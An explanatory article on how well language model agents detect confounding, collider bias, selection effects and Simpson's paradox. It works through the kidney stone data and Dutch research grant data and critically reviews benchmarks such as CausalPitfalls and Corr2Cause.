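# How well language model agents detect confounding, missing data and selection effects

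## How data can mislead, and what it means to detect it

A language model agent is a system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, works through a task in several steps and uses tools, for instance to run code or request more data. Researchers and companies now give such agents whole datasets and ask for a written conclusion, often with little supervision. An agent's code can be correct and its conclusion still wrong, because a dataset can mislead even when every entry is accurate. This can happen when two variables share a hidden cause, when the cases were selected in a skewed way, when values are missing for a reason rather than by chance, or when the recorded outcome is a stand-in for the one of interest. Statisticians have studied these faults for more than a century, but most tests of whether agents detect them date from 2025 and 2026.

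### The main faults

A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so creates or distorts an association between them. For example, ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because hot weather increases both. *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of a textbook by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), uses this example to distinguish observing a variable from intervening on it. Low ice cream sales predict less crime that day, but closing the ice cream shops would not change the amount of crime.

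A collider is a variable influenced by two others, and selecting on it creates an association between them. Suppose a restaurant stays in business if either its food or its location is good. Among the restaurants still open, those in bad locations will tend to have good food, so a visitor might wrongly conclude that a good location makes the food worse. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives a simpler example with two independent coins. Once we know that at least one landed tails, the result of one coin gives us information about the other.

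Confounders and colliders are easy to mix up, since both are correlated with the supposed cause and with the outcome. A medical review, *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk*, notes that a collider, or common effect, can appear to meet the usual checklist for a confounder. An analyst who adjusts for a collider in the belief that it is a confounder adds a distortion instead of removing one.

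A selection effect is a distortion that occurs when a case's chance of entering the data depends on the variables being studied. Online product reviews come largely from delighted or furious buyers, so they are a poor guide to the typical buyer's satisfaction. Survivorship bias is a selection effect in which the data include only the cases that lasted. For example, old refrigerators seem better built than new ones partly because the badly built old ones have been scrapped.

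A proxy outcome is a recorded outcome used in place of the one that matters. For example, a phone that measures exercise by counting steps will record a keen cyclist as inactive. The best-known medical example uses health costs as a proxy for health needs.

A bathroom scale that sends its readings to a phone can illustrate the three kinds of missing values. If the battery fails on arbitrary days, the readings are missing completely at random. The chance of a gap is unrelated to the weight or anything else in the log, so the remaining days are a fair sample. If the owner often skips weekends, regardless of weight, the readings are missing at random. Despite the name, the gaps follow a pattern, but it depends only on something in the log (the date), so an analyst can correct for it. If the owner skips the mornings after a heavy dinner to avoid seeing a high number, the readings are missing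 not at random. The chance of a gap then depends on the unseen weight itself, even after accounting for everything observed. The data cannot confirm this, because the values that would show it are missing.

### Simpson's paradox in the kidney stone data

Simpson's paradox is an association in the whole dataset that reverses or vanishes within its subgroups. The standard real example comes from Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, who compared ways of removing kidney stones. A treatment counted as successful if, after three months, the stones were gone or smaller than two millimetres. Open surgery (treatment A) succeeded in 273 of 350 patients and a keyhole operation (treatment B) in 289 of 350. A third method, which breaks the stones with shock waves, did better than either, but the paradox concerns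 the first two. In the web essay *Confounding*, Bottou (2018) sets out the counts by stone size:

| | Small stones | Large stones | All stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| B, keyhole surgery | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A has a higher success rate than B for both small and large stones, but B has the higher rate when the two groups are pooled. B is ahead because most of its patients had small stones, which are easier to treat with either method. Doctors tried to avoid open surgery (treatment A) and its complications except for patients with very large stones, so three quarters of A's patients had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of B's. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* calculates from the same counts that 88% of small-stone operations succeeded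 and 72% of large-stone ones, a gap of 16 points, while the pooled gap between the treatments is only 5.

To find out which operation works better, one has to estimate what would happen if every patient had A, and then if every patient had B. Write x for the treatment, y for success and z for stone size. The pooled success rate of a treatment is an average of its success rates at each stone size, weighted by the mix of stones that this treatment happened to receive:

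P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

Now imagine assigning everyone to treatment x, which causal notation writes as do(x). Two things stay as they were. The assignment does not alter anybody's stones, so the share of each size is still P(z), the share among all 700 patients. Nor does it alter how a stone of a given size responds to a given operation, so P(y | x, z) stays the same too. What changes is that treatment no longer depends on stone size, and each treatment therefore faces the same mix. The result is the adjustment formula:

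P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones. For treatment A the formula gives 81/87 × 0.51 + 192/263 × 0.49, or 83.3%. For B it gives 234/270 × 0.51 + 55/80 × 0.49, or 77.9%. So A leads by about five points, whereas B leads by about five points in the pooled comparison. *The Effects of Interventions* uses the same counts in an invented example about a drug and the sex of the patients, and gets 0.832 and 0.782 using rounded rates.

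The adjusted figures are right only if stone size is the sole confounder, and Bottou doubts that anyone can know this. For example, the availability of an experienced surgeon could have affected both the choice of operation and its success, and accounting for it might reverse the conclusion again. Fenton, Neil and Constantinou (2015) construct a similar case in *Simpson's Paradox and the implications for medical trials*. In their imaginary trial of 800 people, 63% recover on a drug and 52% on a placebo, and the drug also does better among men and among women. But when the same people are split by age as well as sex, the drug does ten percentage points worse than the placebo in all four groups. It looked better before because 320 of the 400 people who took it were young, and the young recover more often anyway. They present this as a problem for randomised trials, which seems overstated, since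 random assignment would almost never produce such an uneven split. The warning does apply to records of what doctors and patients chose to do, such as the kidney stone data.

### The same table with the opposite answer

The subgroups do not always give the better answer. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) show this in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, the textbook that contains that chapter, by keeping every count and changing what the rows and columns represent. In the new version, row A holds patients who took no drug and row B holds patients who took one. The columns, which separated small stones from large, now separate low from high blood pressure, measured at the end of the study. The drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, and it also has a toxic effect.

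Within each column the drug takers now do worse, because comparing patients with equal blood pressure leaves out the drug's benefit and keeps its toxicity. But the drug itself lowered blood pressure, so 77% of those who took it ended with low blood pressure, against 25% of the others. Adjusting for blood pressure would give both groups the same mix, 51% low and 49% high, and so remove the drug's main benefit from the comparison. The pooled recovery rates, 83% with the drug and 78% without, are therefore the right ones to use, provided that nothing else influenced who took the drug.

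The counts alone cannot establish which of the two explanations is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) states that any data from a model in which the third variable is a common cause could also have come from one in which it lies on the path from treatment to outcome. Choosing between the models requires knowledge from outside the table, such as the fact that a kidney stone's size is set before treatment. Programs can search datasets for reversals automatically, but Teng and Lin (2026) caution in *De-paradox Tree* that the results of a purely statistical search may still mislead because the search ignores causal structure.

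A variable is not always safe to adjust for just because it precedes the treatment. The accepted rule, the back-door criterion, requires that the variables adjusted for are not effects of the treatment and that they block every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the treatment. Pearl gives an example of a variable that precedes the treatment but should not be adjusted for. It is a collider, caused by two hidden factors, one of which also affects the treatment and the other the outcome, so adjusting for it creates a false association between the treatment and the outcome.

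An agent given only the counts, with columns headed X, Y and Z, cannot work out which treatment is better, and a confident answer either way would be a guess. In *The Simpson's paradox unraveled*, Hernán, Clayton and Keiding (2011) attribute errors over the paradox to this habit of removing a problem's causal context. A fair test has to supply that context, or at least variable names from which a reader can infer it.

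### How test makers obtain a known answer

Real data don't include the true effect of a treatment, so test makers often generate their data from a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each variable is produced from its causes. A model for the kidney stone example would need three equations. The first draws a stone size at random, the second assigns an operation with a probability that depends on the size, and the third produces success or failure from the size, the operation and chance. To find the true effect, the test maker replaces the second equation so that every simulated patient gets operation A, runs the model, does the same for B and compares the success rates.

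Pearl described a version of this in 2013 as a guessing game. A challenger writes a model whose data show a reversal and tells an analyst the story behind it but not the numbers. The analyst decides whether to trust the pooled data or the data split into groups, and the challenger checks the decision against a randomised trial simulated on the model. Tests of language models now follow a similar plan. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalPitfalls, a benchmark built from 75 simulated datasets of more than 500 cases each. The datasets cover 15 kinds of problem, and the coefficients in the equations that generate the data determine the true effects.

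Such an answer is certain only for the world the equations describe, and an agent can get it right by habit, without understanding the problem. In the Simpson's paradox tasks of CausalPitfalls, the variable that divides the data is by assumption a confounder, so an agent that split every table by every available variable would choose the right reading every time. The same habit would lead it to the wrong reading in the blood pressure example.

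### Four achievements

The claim that an agent "can detect confounding" may mean several things. The weakest is prompted detection, or finding a problem after the question has named it or hinted at it. CausalPitfalls asks each question in five wordings. In the easiest wording for Simpson's paradox, it names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether the paradox is present. This is a useful test of whether the model can carry out an adjustment, but not of whether it would notice the confounder without being told.

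Unprompted detection means finding a problem that nothing in the request mentions. CausalPitfalls, in its middle wording, still asks the model to account for relevant confounders, without naming them. Its hardest wording asks only whether the treatment causally affects the outcome. Even the word "causally" is something of a hint, because it reminds a trained reader that confounders exist. A hospital manager would more likely ask which operation has the better record, and the literal answer is operation B.

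Detecting flaws is of little use if an agent also raises many false alarms, meaning that it reports problems the data do not contain. A test therefore needs some datasets without flaws, because otherwise an agent that always reports a flaw will score perfectly. False alarms matter more when the flaw is rare. Simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that reversals should appear in no more than about 3% of tables drawn at random. If an agent examines 100 such tables, finds all three reversals and wrongly reports one in a tenth of the other 97, it will raise about thirteen alarms, about ten of them false. Real datasets are not random draws, and analysts can divide them in many ways, so the true rate of reversals could well be higher.

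The fourth achievement is changing the analysis after detecting a problem. An agent may write in its notes that surgeons sent the large stones to open surgery, yet still recommend B because its overall success rate is higher, at 83% against 78%. The report then includes the warning, but its conclusion is the same as if the agent had noticed nothing. The change also has to suit the problem. Dividing the table is right in the stone example but wrong in the blood pressure one, and if an important confounder was never recorded, the right change may be to give no estimate.

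An agent can succeed at one of these and fail at the next, so it is hard to tell from a single "causal reasoning" score which ones the agent managed.

### Telling an audit from recognition

An agent can reach a correct diagnosis in two ways. In a data audit, it checks how the data arose and whether they support the diagnosis, so its conclusion changes when the data change. In textbook recognition, it reaches the diagnosis because the task resembles a known example, without making those checks. People do this too, and it often works for familiar cases. The kidney stone counts are very familiar. The pair 81 of 87 and 234 of 270 appears in teaching material as data on small stones, on male patients and on patients with low blood pressure, so a model trained on such texts may be able to give the standard diagnosis before computing anything. The answer alone doesn't show which method the agent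 used, so test makers have to vary the task and check how this affects the answer.

Du and colleagues tested whether models judge a drink by its name or by the data. They simulated people who drank it, with lifestyle and health awareness as confounders, and called the drink either HealthPlus or UltraSugar. The name had no effect on health in the simulation. Under each name, the drink was beneficial in one dataset and harmful in the other. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial all four times. It would have passed a test that changed only the names, but changing the data showed that its answer did not depend on the evidence either. The models are old and the published table has only one verdict for each combination of name and dataset, so the results are little evidence of how often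 such errors occur, but they show why a test should change both the names and the data.

However, names also give legitimate information about causes. Renaming a drink should not change the conclusion, but relabelling "stone size" as "blood pressure after treatment" should reverse it, even though every count stays the same. An agent would fail the first test if it trusted names blindly and the second if it ignored them.

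We can also make the opposite change to the kidney stone example by keeping the story and changing the counts. If both operations had received the same mix of stones, 51% small and 49% large, with the same success rates at each size as before, the pooled rates would be 83% for A and 78% for B. A would then be better overall as well as within each size. An agent that still reports Simpson's paradox has responded to the familiar story instead of the data.

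CausalPitfalls uses five wordings to remove hints, which measures how much a model's success depended on the questioner's help. Success without hints is weaker evidence that the model detected the problem from the data, because a model can recognise a famous example without any hint. The test is more informative when the data are unfamiliar.

The last kind of evidence comes from look-alike cases, which share the outward features of a known example but lack its problem. A famous example is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (Lu, 2023) reports that the university accepted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants, yet most departments accepted women at a higher rate than men. This pattern, an instance of Simpson's paradox, arose because women tended to apply where admission was harder. Du and colleagues gave their models real data on research grants in the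 Netherlands, which look similar because they list success rates for men and women by discipline. But women did not apply disproportionately to the more competitive disciplines, so the Berkeley explanation does not apply. Within the disciplines, a comparison that allowed for chance and for the number of tests found no statistical evidence of bias. Every model tested made an error, either treating the raw percentages as bias or invoking Simpson's paradox, which a count of applications by discipline would have ruled out. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asked whether the data reveal bias in favour of men. Repeating the test with neutral wording would show how many of the errors came from that suggestion.

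## Simpson's paradox and Berkson's paradox as hints are removed

Du and colleagues presented CausalPitfalls at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It consists mainly of scored questions about simulated data, grouped into 15 challenges, each with five datasets and five question wordings. Two of the challenges are Simpson's paradox and Berkson's paradox, the false association that comes from selecting on a collider. The other 13 cover tasks such as estimating the size of an effect, telling cause from consequence and applying a result to a different population.

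### Two datasets with the same shape

In the paper's example of Simpson's paradox, three binary columns record whether each patient is young or old, whether they received a drug, and whether they recovered. Age influences both who gets the drug and who recovers. The drug appears to help across all patients but does harm within each age group, so the right analysis splits the data by age.

The example of Berkson's paradox also has three two-valued columns: disease A, disease B and hospitalisation. The diseases are independent, but each makes a hospital stay more likely. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 10% chance of each disease. About 100 will have both, 900 only A, 900 only B and 8,100 neither. If the hospital admits half of the people with at least one of the diseases and 5% of the rest, its patients will be 50 with both diseases, 450 with only A, 450 with only B and 405 with neither.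 Disease B then affects 10% of the patients who have A and 53% of those who don't, as if A protected against B. The right analysis uses all 10,000 people and leaves hospitalisation out.

An agent that always splits the data by the third column will therefore do well on Simpson's paradox and produce a false finding on Berkson's. The pair is a useful test because the agent has to work out from what the columns mean that a drug cannot change a patient's age, but a disease can put someone in hospital.

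The marking is less well designed. For full marks on Simpson's paradox, an answer must acknowledge the confounder, describe the relationships within the subgroups correctly and state that the overall relationship is misleading. On Berkson's paradox, it must propose the collider structure, state the assumption that the diseases are independent, suggest a valid correction and conclude that there is no true association. One such correction is inverse probability weighting, which gives extra weight to the kinds of people underrepresented because of the selection. But the hospitalisation column contains both "yes" and "no", so the data apparently include people outside hospital. If so, comparing A and B across everyone gives the right answer without any correction. A model that did this without mentioning hospitalisation could still get no marks, because it didn't describe the selection bias that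 its analysis had avoided.

GPT-4o marked all the answers. Three doctoral students in statistics independently marked 150 of them, and GPT-4o's marks differed from theirs by an average of 11% of the maximum, or 8% on the two confounding and selection challenges. Du and colleagues regard this as close agreement, but it is less reassuring where marks are low. The average score on Berkson's paradox without code was 11%, so a grader that gave every answer zero would also have been off by only about 11% on average. There is no sign that GPT-4o favoured its own answers. It was one of the five models tested in an earlier version of the paper, and it had the lowest average without code.

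### Scores with and without code

Each model answered under two conditions. In direct prompting, the prompt contained the whole dataset of more than 500 rows and an instruction not to use code. Answers were limited to 1,000 tokens (about 750 words), too few to tally the rows in writing. In the condition with code, the model received the question, the column names and the first ten rows, and wrote a Python program. The researchers ran the program and gave the model the output to interpret. This made the model a very limited agent, since it could not run a second analysis to follow up a surprising result.

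| Model | Simpson, direct | Simpson, with code | Berkson, direct | Berkson, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 47% | 76% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 62% | 9% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 37% | 59% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34% | 56% | 6% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 47% | 7% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| Average of all ten models | 31% | 41% | 11% | 17% |

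Across the two challenges, using code raised o4-mini's score from 41% to 62% and GPT-4.1's from 17% to 47%. Much of the difficulty in direct prompting was therefore probably arithmetic, because a model can identify age as possibly relevant and still fail to count recoveries in four groups across 500 rows. All the models in the table did better on Simpson's paradox than on Berkson's. This could be because they tend to split data by whatever column is available, but the stricter marking of Berkson's paradox could also explain it.

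The detailed results don't support a caption near the start of the paper, which states that code leads to substantial gains on every task and brings the models closer together. Averaged over the ten models, scores fell with code in seven of the 15 challenges. For example, the average fell from 43% to 35% on estimating causal effects, and from 51% to 41% on a challenge in which a confounder affects both an intermediate variable and the outcome. Even o4-mini, the best model overall, dropped from 41% to 23% on identifying which of two variables causes the other. The models also moved further apart on Simpson's paradox, where scores ranged from 24% to 47% without code and from 9% to 76% with it.

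Crashing programs explain part of this. Du and colleagues reran the test and gave each model one chance to repair code that had failed. Mistral 7B's overall average had fallen from 14% with direct prompting to 8% with code, and it rose to 18% with the repair. All ten models then had a higher overall average than with direct prompting, although Llama 3.1 70B gained less than one point. The paper gives only overall averages for this rerun, so it doesn't show whether every task improved.

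In the condition with code, a model had to choose its analysis after seeing only ten rows, which are far too few to reveal a reversal. If its program split the patients by age, it did so because of the question or the column name, and the output could only test that choice afterwards. This is a sensible way to start, and human analysts do it too. But a good score on a dataset about age, a drug and recovery is therefore weak evidence that the model would find an unfamiliar confounder with an uninformative name.

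### What the fall in scores measures

Over all 15 challenges, o4-mini's score fell from 61% on the easiest wording to 18% on the hardest with direct prompting, and from 57% to 33% with code. The wordings differ in more than their hints, so these drops don't measure only the difference between prompted and unprompted detection. The table below shows what each wording of the Simpson's paradox question contains. The scores are o4-mini's averages over all challenges in the earlier version of the paper and differ slightly from the final ones.

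| Wording | Mention of the confounder | What the question asks the model to report | Direct | With code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | named, with an instruction to adjust for it | whether the paradox is present, adjusted rates with confidence intervals, a recommendation | 60% | 55% |
| Easy | named as a potential influence | an assessment of the paradox, adjusted effects with uncertainty, a recommendation | 54% | 49% |
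| Medium | "relevant confounders" | adjusted effects with uncertainty, a justified recommendation | 49% | 48% |
| Hard | "potential confounders" | nothing specific | 31% | 31% |
| Very hard | none | nothing specific | 18% | 30% |

The largest drop comes between the medium and hard wordings, where the hint about confounders hardly changes but the list of things to report disappears. The drop is 18 points in each condition, a little under half of the total fall in direct prompting and about 70% of the fall with code. The marking rewards several things that are not mentioned in the barest question. For example, full marks for estimating causal effects require a measure of uncertainty, at least one diagnostic check and a discussion of limitations. A short, correct answer to "does the treatment affect the outcome?" would lose marks for leaving these out.

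It is hard to calculate how many marks were lost in this way because the paper doesn't give point values for its marking schemes. The 18-point drop is only a rough estimate, since a request for "adjusted effects" is itself a hint that something needs adjusting, and the other challenges may not follow the wording of Simpson's paradox exactly. Still, a substantial part of the drop probably occurred because the models left things out of their answers rather than because they failed to detect them.

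The step from the hard to the very hard wording is a better measure of unprompted detection, since it removes the mention of confounders and little else. At this step, o4-mini lost 13 points without code but less than one with code, which suggests that with code it adjusted for confounders about as often without the reminder. Other models did worse even with code, with DeepSeek-chat falling from 26% to 14% and GPT-4o from 22% to 12%. The hardest question ends with the words "without additional hints", which might alert a model that there is something to find.

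Programs failed most often on the easiest wording, possibly because its detailed instructions led the models to write more complicated code. If all the programs had worked, scores with code would probably have fallen more steeply as hints were removed.

None of these figures shows how often a model detected Simpson's paradox unprompted, because the paper doesn't break down the scores for that challenge by wording. Even o4-mini could have scored its 76% without ever doing so, since a model with full marks on the four easier wordings and none on the hardest would average 80%. The paper also doesn't report how often a model recommended the harmful drug, which is the figure a doctor would care about most.

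### The Dutch research grants

All five datasets for Simpson's paradox contain the paradox, so a model that reported it every time would never raise a false alarm. The real data on Dutch research grants provide a partial check. *Gender contributes to personal research funding success in The Netherlands* (van der Lee and Ellemers, 2015) covers 2,823 applications for an early-career grant from the Netherlands Organization for Scientific Research. Men won 290 grants from 1,635 applications (17.7%) and women won 177 from 1,188 (14.9%). A standard chi-squared test gives P = 0.045, so if men and women were equally likely to win a grant, a gap at least this large would occur 4.5% of the time. The result is borderline, since a common refinement of the test, the continuity correction, gives P = 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

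The study's table of results by discipline is available in a package for the statistical language R, whose documentation, dslabs' *Gender bias in research funding in the Netherlands*, lists its columns. Here the disciplines run from the lowest overall success rate to the highest:

| Discipline | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences | 13.4% | 65 of 425 (15.3%) | 47 of 409 (11.5%) |
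| Medical sciences | 14.9% | 46 of 245 (18.8%) | 29 of 260 (11.2%) |
| Interdisciplinary | 15.8% | 12 of 105 (11.4%) | 17 of 78 (21.8%) |
| Humanities | 16.4% | 33 of 230 (14.3%) | 32 of 166 (19.3%) |
| Technical sciences | 17.1% | 30 of 189 (15.9%) | 13 of 62 (21.0%) |
| Earth and life sciences | 19.9% | 38 of 156 (24.4%) | 18 of 126 (14.3%) |
| Physical sciences | 20.1% | 26 of 135 (19.3%) | 9 of 39 (23.1%) |
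| Chemical sciences | 26.2% | 22 of 83 (26.5%) | 10 of 39 (25.6%) |
| Physics | 26.3% | 18 of 67 (26.9%) | 2 of 9 (22.2%) |

Women applied disproportionately to the more competitive disciplines, although Du and colleagues say they did not and rule out Simpson's paradox for that reason. The social and medical sciences, which had the lowest success rates, received 56% of the women's applications and 41% of the men's. If men and women had done equally well within every discipline, this difference alone would have put men about 1.1 points ahead overall. So the explanation for the Berkeley admissions figures partly applies here.

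The mix of disciplines does not account for the whole gap of 2.8 points. If we use the adjustment formula from the kidney stone example to give men and women the same mix, the success rates become 17.5% for men and 15.9% for women. The gap shrinks to 1.6 points but does not reverse. There is no general reversal within disciplines either, since men lead in five and women in four. If there were no association within disciplines, a remaining gap of this size would still arise by chance about one time in five. The data are therefore compatible with no association, but also with a modest disadvantage for women, so they don't establish Simpson's paradox.

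The results for individual disciplines don't establish bias either. The clearest gap in favour of men is in the medical sciences, where the chi-squared test with the continuity correction gives P = 0.02. With nine disciplines to test, there is a 37% chance that at least one P value will fall below 0.05 even if men and women have equal chances in all of them. A strict correction for nine tests would require P to be below about 0.006. The table also contains nothing about the quality of the applications, so neither a statistically significant difference in success rates nor equal rates would show whether reviewers were biased. When the research institute RoRI reported a study of several funders that found no gender gap in funding rates, it warned that equal numbers can mask bias.

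Discipline is not a confounder here, because it does not influence an applicant's gender. If anything, gender influences the choice of discipline, which then affects the chance of a grant. This makes discipline more like blood pressure after treatment than the size of a kidney stone. Adjusting for discipline is right for testing whether women do worse than men in the same field, but not for testing whether women do worse overall, including through the fields they enter. *Female-dominated disciplines have lower evaluated research quality and funding success rates* (James, Buelow and colleagues, 2024) found, in data from 30 countries, that disciplines with more women have lower funding success, for men and women alike. If funders undervalue those fields because women work in them, adjusting for discipline would hide the disadvantage.

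### A published dispute over the same table

Statisticians and psychologists argued over these data ten years before they were given to the language models. *Dutch research funding, gender bias, and Simpson's paradox* (Albers, 2015), a letter to the journal that had published the study, called the study's statistical procedure inappropriate because of the paradox. (The letter gives the women's success rate as 14.4%, apparently by mistake. The counts give 14.9%, as does a Physics Today summary, *Controversial Dutch study shows women continue to face gender bias in academia* (2015).) In *Reply to Albers* (2015), Van der Lee and Ellemers conceded that the overall effect of gender was no longer significant after correcting for discipline, but pointed out that the gap varied between disciplines by more than chance would suggest (P = 0.025). The counts in the table above reproduce their test statistic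 of 17.57.

This test casts doubt on the reading that Du and colleagues give as correct, that the differences between disciplines look like random variation. They based it on a plot of the nine gaps, each divided by its standard error, in which the points lay close to the line expected from chance. With only nine points, such a plot is less sensitive than a formal test. The test still doesn't show that reviewers generally favoured men, because the variation runs in both directions. In interdisciplinary research, for example, women succeeded nearly twice as often as men. Van der Lee and Ellemers also had evidence outside the table. Women received lower ratings for "quality of researcher" but not for the quality of their proposals, and the instructions to reviewers contained language that favoured men.

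The two errors that Du and colleagues report, attributing the raw percentages to gender and "considering Simpson's paradox", match the two sides of the published dispute, so the models may have been repeating their training data. Both letters appeared in a prominent journal, and the R package's documentation has "gender bias" in its title. But a model that wasn't trained on the dispute could give the same answers, since the resemblance to the Berkeley example could suggest Simpson's paradox and the leading question could suggest bias. The paper doesn't publish the answers or report which model gave which, so we can't tell whether the errors came from training data on the dispute or from these cues. One could test this with a new country, new disciplines and counts in which men and women applied to each field in equal proportions.

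The verdict that every model failed also seems too harsh. A model that raised Simpson's paradox as a possibility to check was right to do so, given where women applied. If it asserted that the paradox explained the whole gap, it raised a false alarm, but a professional statistician had come close to making the same claim in print. The case is poor evidence about how often models see the paradox where it is absent, because it is a single dataset with a leading question and a disputed answer.

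Later findings make it even harder to use the case as a test, because a model that recognises it may now draw on a different result. The Dutch funder took measures against gender bias in 2015. *Gender differences in Dutch research funding over time* (Albers, van der Molen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 16,249 applications from 2012 onwards across three grants, including the early-career one, and found strong evidence that the effect of gender had shifted in favour of women. We can infer little from this shift about how reviewers judged the earlier applications.

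### Whether the scores still hold

The ten models date from 2023 to early 2025, and no rerun of CausalPitfalls on newer models appears to be public. The nearest substitute is *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which uses an older set of questions called CLadder. The CLadder questions include back-door adjustment and collider bias, but they give the relevant probabilities in words, so there is no dataset to inspect. Overall accuracy was 71% for a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 76% for GPT-5.2 in its basic setting. The gain is small given the large age gap, but the test measures how well models calculate from a stated problem, not how well they find a problem in data.

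*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) measures false alarms by asking models to judge short written claims, including one based on Simpson's paradox. It scores separately how many invalid claims a model rejects and how many valid ones it accepts. On claims about associations, GPT-5.2 rejected every invalid claim and accepted 90% of the valid ones. Where flaws are rare, wrongly rejecting one valid claim in ten would still make most of the model's objections false alarms. Judging a claim is also easier than auditing a dataset, because the claim identifies the inference to check. *CausalGame* (2026) tests agents that work more independently. On its two variants labelled "simpson", Claude Opus 4.7 scored 81 and 76, and GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting scored 49 and 58.

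The absolute scores from CausalPitfalls are therefore probably too low for current agents. Some failures came from crashed programs, tallying hundreds of rows without code, and the limit on answer length, and an agent that can run code repeatedly avoids most of these. It is less clear whether newer agents detect the paradoxes as well unprompted as they do when prompted. The original scores included marks for details the prompts didn't request, so even a rerun would need to score the verdict separately to measure the difference.

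## When variable names and expectations contradict the data

To choose the right analysis, an agent must work out what a dataset's columns mean, mainly from their names. But the names also lead it to expect a particular result, which the data may contradict. An agent that knows a lot about diamonds or vaccines might report what is usually true instead of what the dataset shows.

### Causal parrots

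Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argued that language models recite causal facts and do not infer them. In one of their examples, a scientist can establish that higher places are colder by taking measurements at many altitudes, but a language model can learn it from an encyclopedia. They conjectured that when a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because its training text contained the answer. This would explain why models get some causal questions right and others wrong, since texts contain errors too. They conceded that the conjecture was probably impossible to prove, because a proof would have to trace the facts in the training data to their origin.

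The experiments by Zečević and colleagues are weak evidence that language models recite causal facts. They asked 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten letters. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, and two other models, Luminous and OPT, answered 50% and 20%. Always saying "yes" would have scored 75%. The models were clearly bad at simple logic, but this doesn't show they recite facts, because there are no facts about A and B to recite. GPT-4 later answered all 20 correctly. The researchers suspected that it had seen the questions, which they had already published, but could not check.

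### Corr2Cause and the renamed letters

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a test called Corr2Cause in which factual knowledge doesn't help. Each question describes two to six variables, named only by letters. It lists which are correlated and which are independent, rules out hidden variables, and makes a causal claim. The model has to decide whether the claim must be true.

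If A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, C must be a collider, meaning that A and B both cause it. A and B would be correlated if C caused both of them or if one influenced the other through C. The claim "A directly causes C" is therefore valid. If all three are correlated but A and B become independent once C is held fixed, three explanations fit: A causes C, which causes B; B causes C, which causes A; or C causes both. The claim is true in only one of these, so it does not follow. Jin and colleagues generated every distinct causal graph with up to six variables and grouped the graphs that imply the same correlations. They marked a claim as valid only if it holds for every graph in its group. This produced more than 200,000 questions.

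About 85% of the claims in the test set are invalid, so a model could be 85% accurate by rejecting everything. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of valid claims that a model accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct. None of the 17 models they tried did well. The best, BART MNLI, scored 33 out of 100, and GPT-4, a much larger model, scored 29. Random guessing scores 20, and accepting every claim, as one version of GPT-3 did, scores 26.

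Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned 17 models by training them further on questions from the test's own training set. The best, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, scored 95. Its score fell to 68 when they reversed the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X, and to 55 when they reworded the claims. GPT-2 Large fell from 94 to 32 after the renaming, not far above the score for accepting every claim. Changing the letters would not affect a model that had learned the rules, so the high scores came partly from patterns in the wording of the training questions.

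Neither set of letters means anything, so this is a different failure from trusting a suggestive name. The models had learned a skill that worked only with familiar symbols. Later work suggests that the problem came from how they learned it. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti et al., 2024) splits the task into fixed sub-questions that follow the steps of a standard algorithm. This improved the results of five models, even with renamed variables or reworded claims.

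Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that the failure is fundamental. They prove that a predictor that in effect judges a text by its similarity to others cannot reliably separate two causal graphs whose descriptions are almost the same. It is unclear how far real models behave like this, and an agent that runs the algorithm as code does not need to judge by similarity. Their introductory example also doesn't fit the Corr2Cause test. It contrasts a chain, in which A causes C and C causes B, with a fork, in which C causes both A and B, and says that the two require opposite answers. But they imply the same correlations, so the correct answer in Corr2Cause for both is that the claim does not follow. Roy and Parbhoo cite GPT-4's score from 2023 as evidence that untrained models fail.

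### When names help

Names can also improve an analysis. Du and colleagues report that Kıcıman and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can infer causal relations from variable names alone, and do so better than traditional statistical methods. Correlations often leave the direction of a cause open, but anyone who understands the words "altitude" and "temperature" knows that altitude affects temperature. *DMCD* (2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts a causal graph from the names and descriptions of the variables, and statistical tests then check the draft against the data. In trials on three real datasets, the drafts improved the final graphs.

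However, a model can also do well at such tasks because it has memorised the answer. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) checked for this by asking GPT-5 nano to list the arrows of several standard causal networks from memory. The model reproduced the Asia network, which is about smoking and lung disease, almost perfectly, but it got two of 15 arrows right for another network and none for a third. Recall could therefore explain a good result on Asia, but it is unlikely to explain one on the other two.

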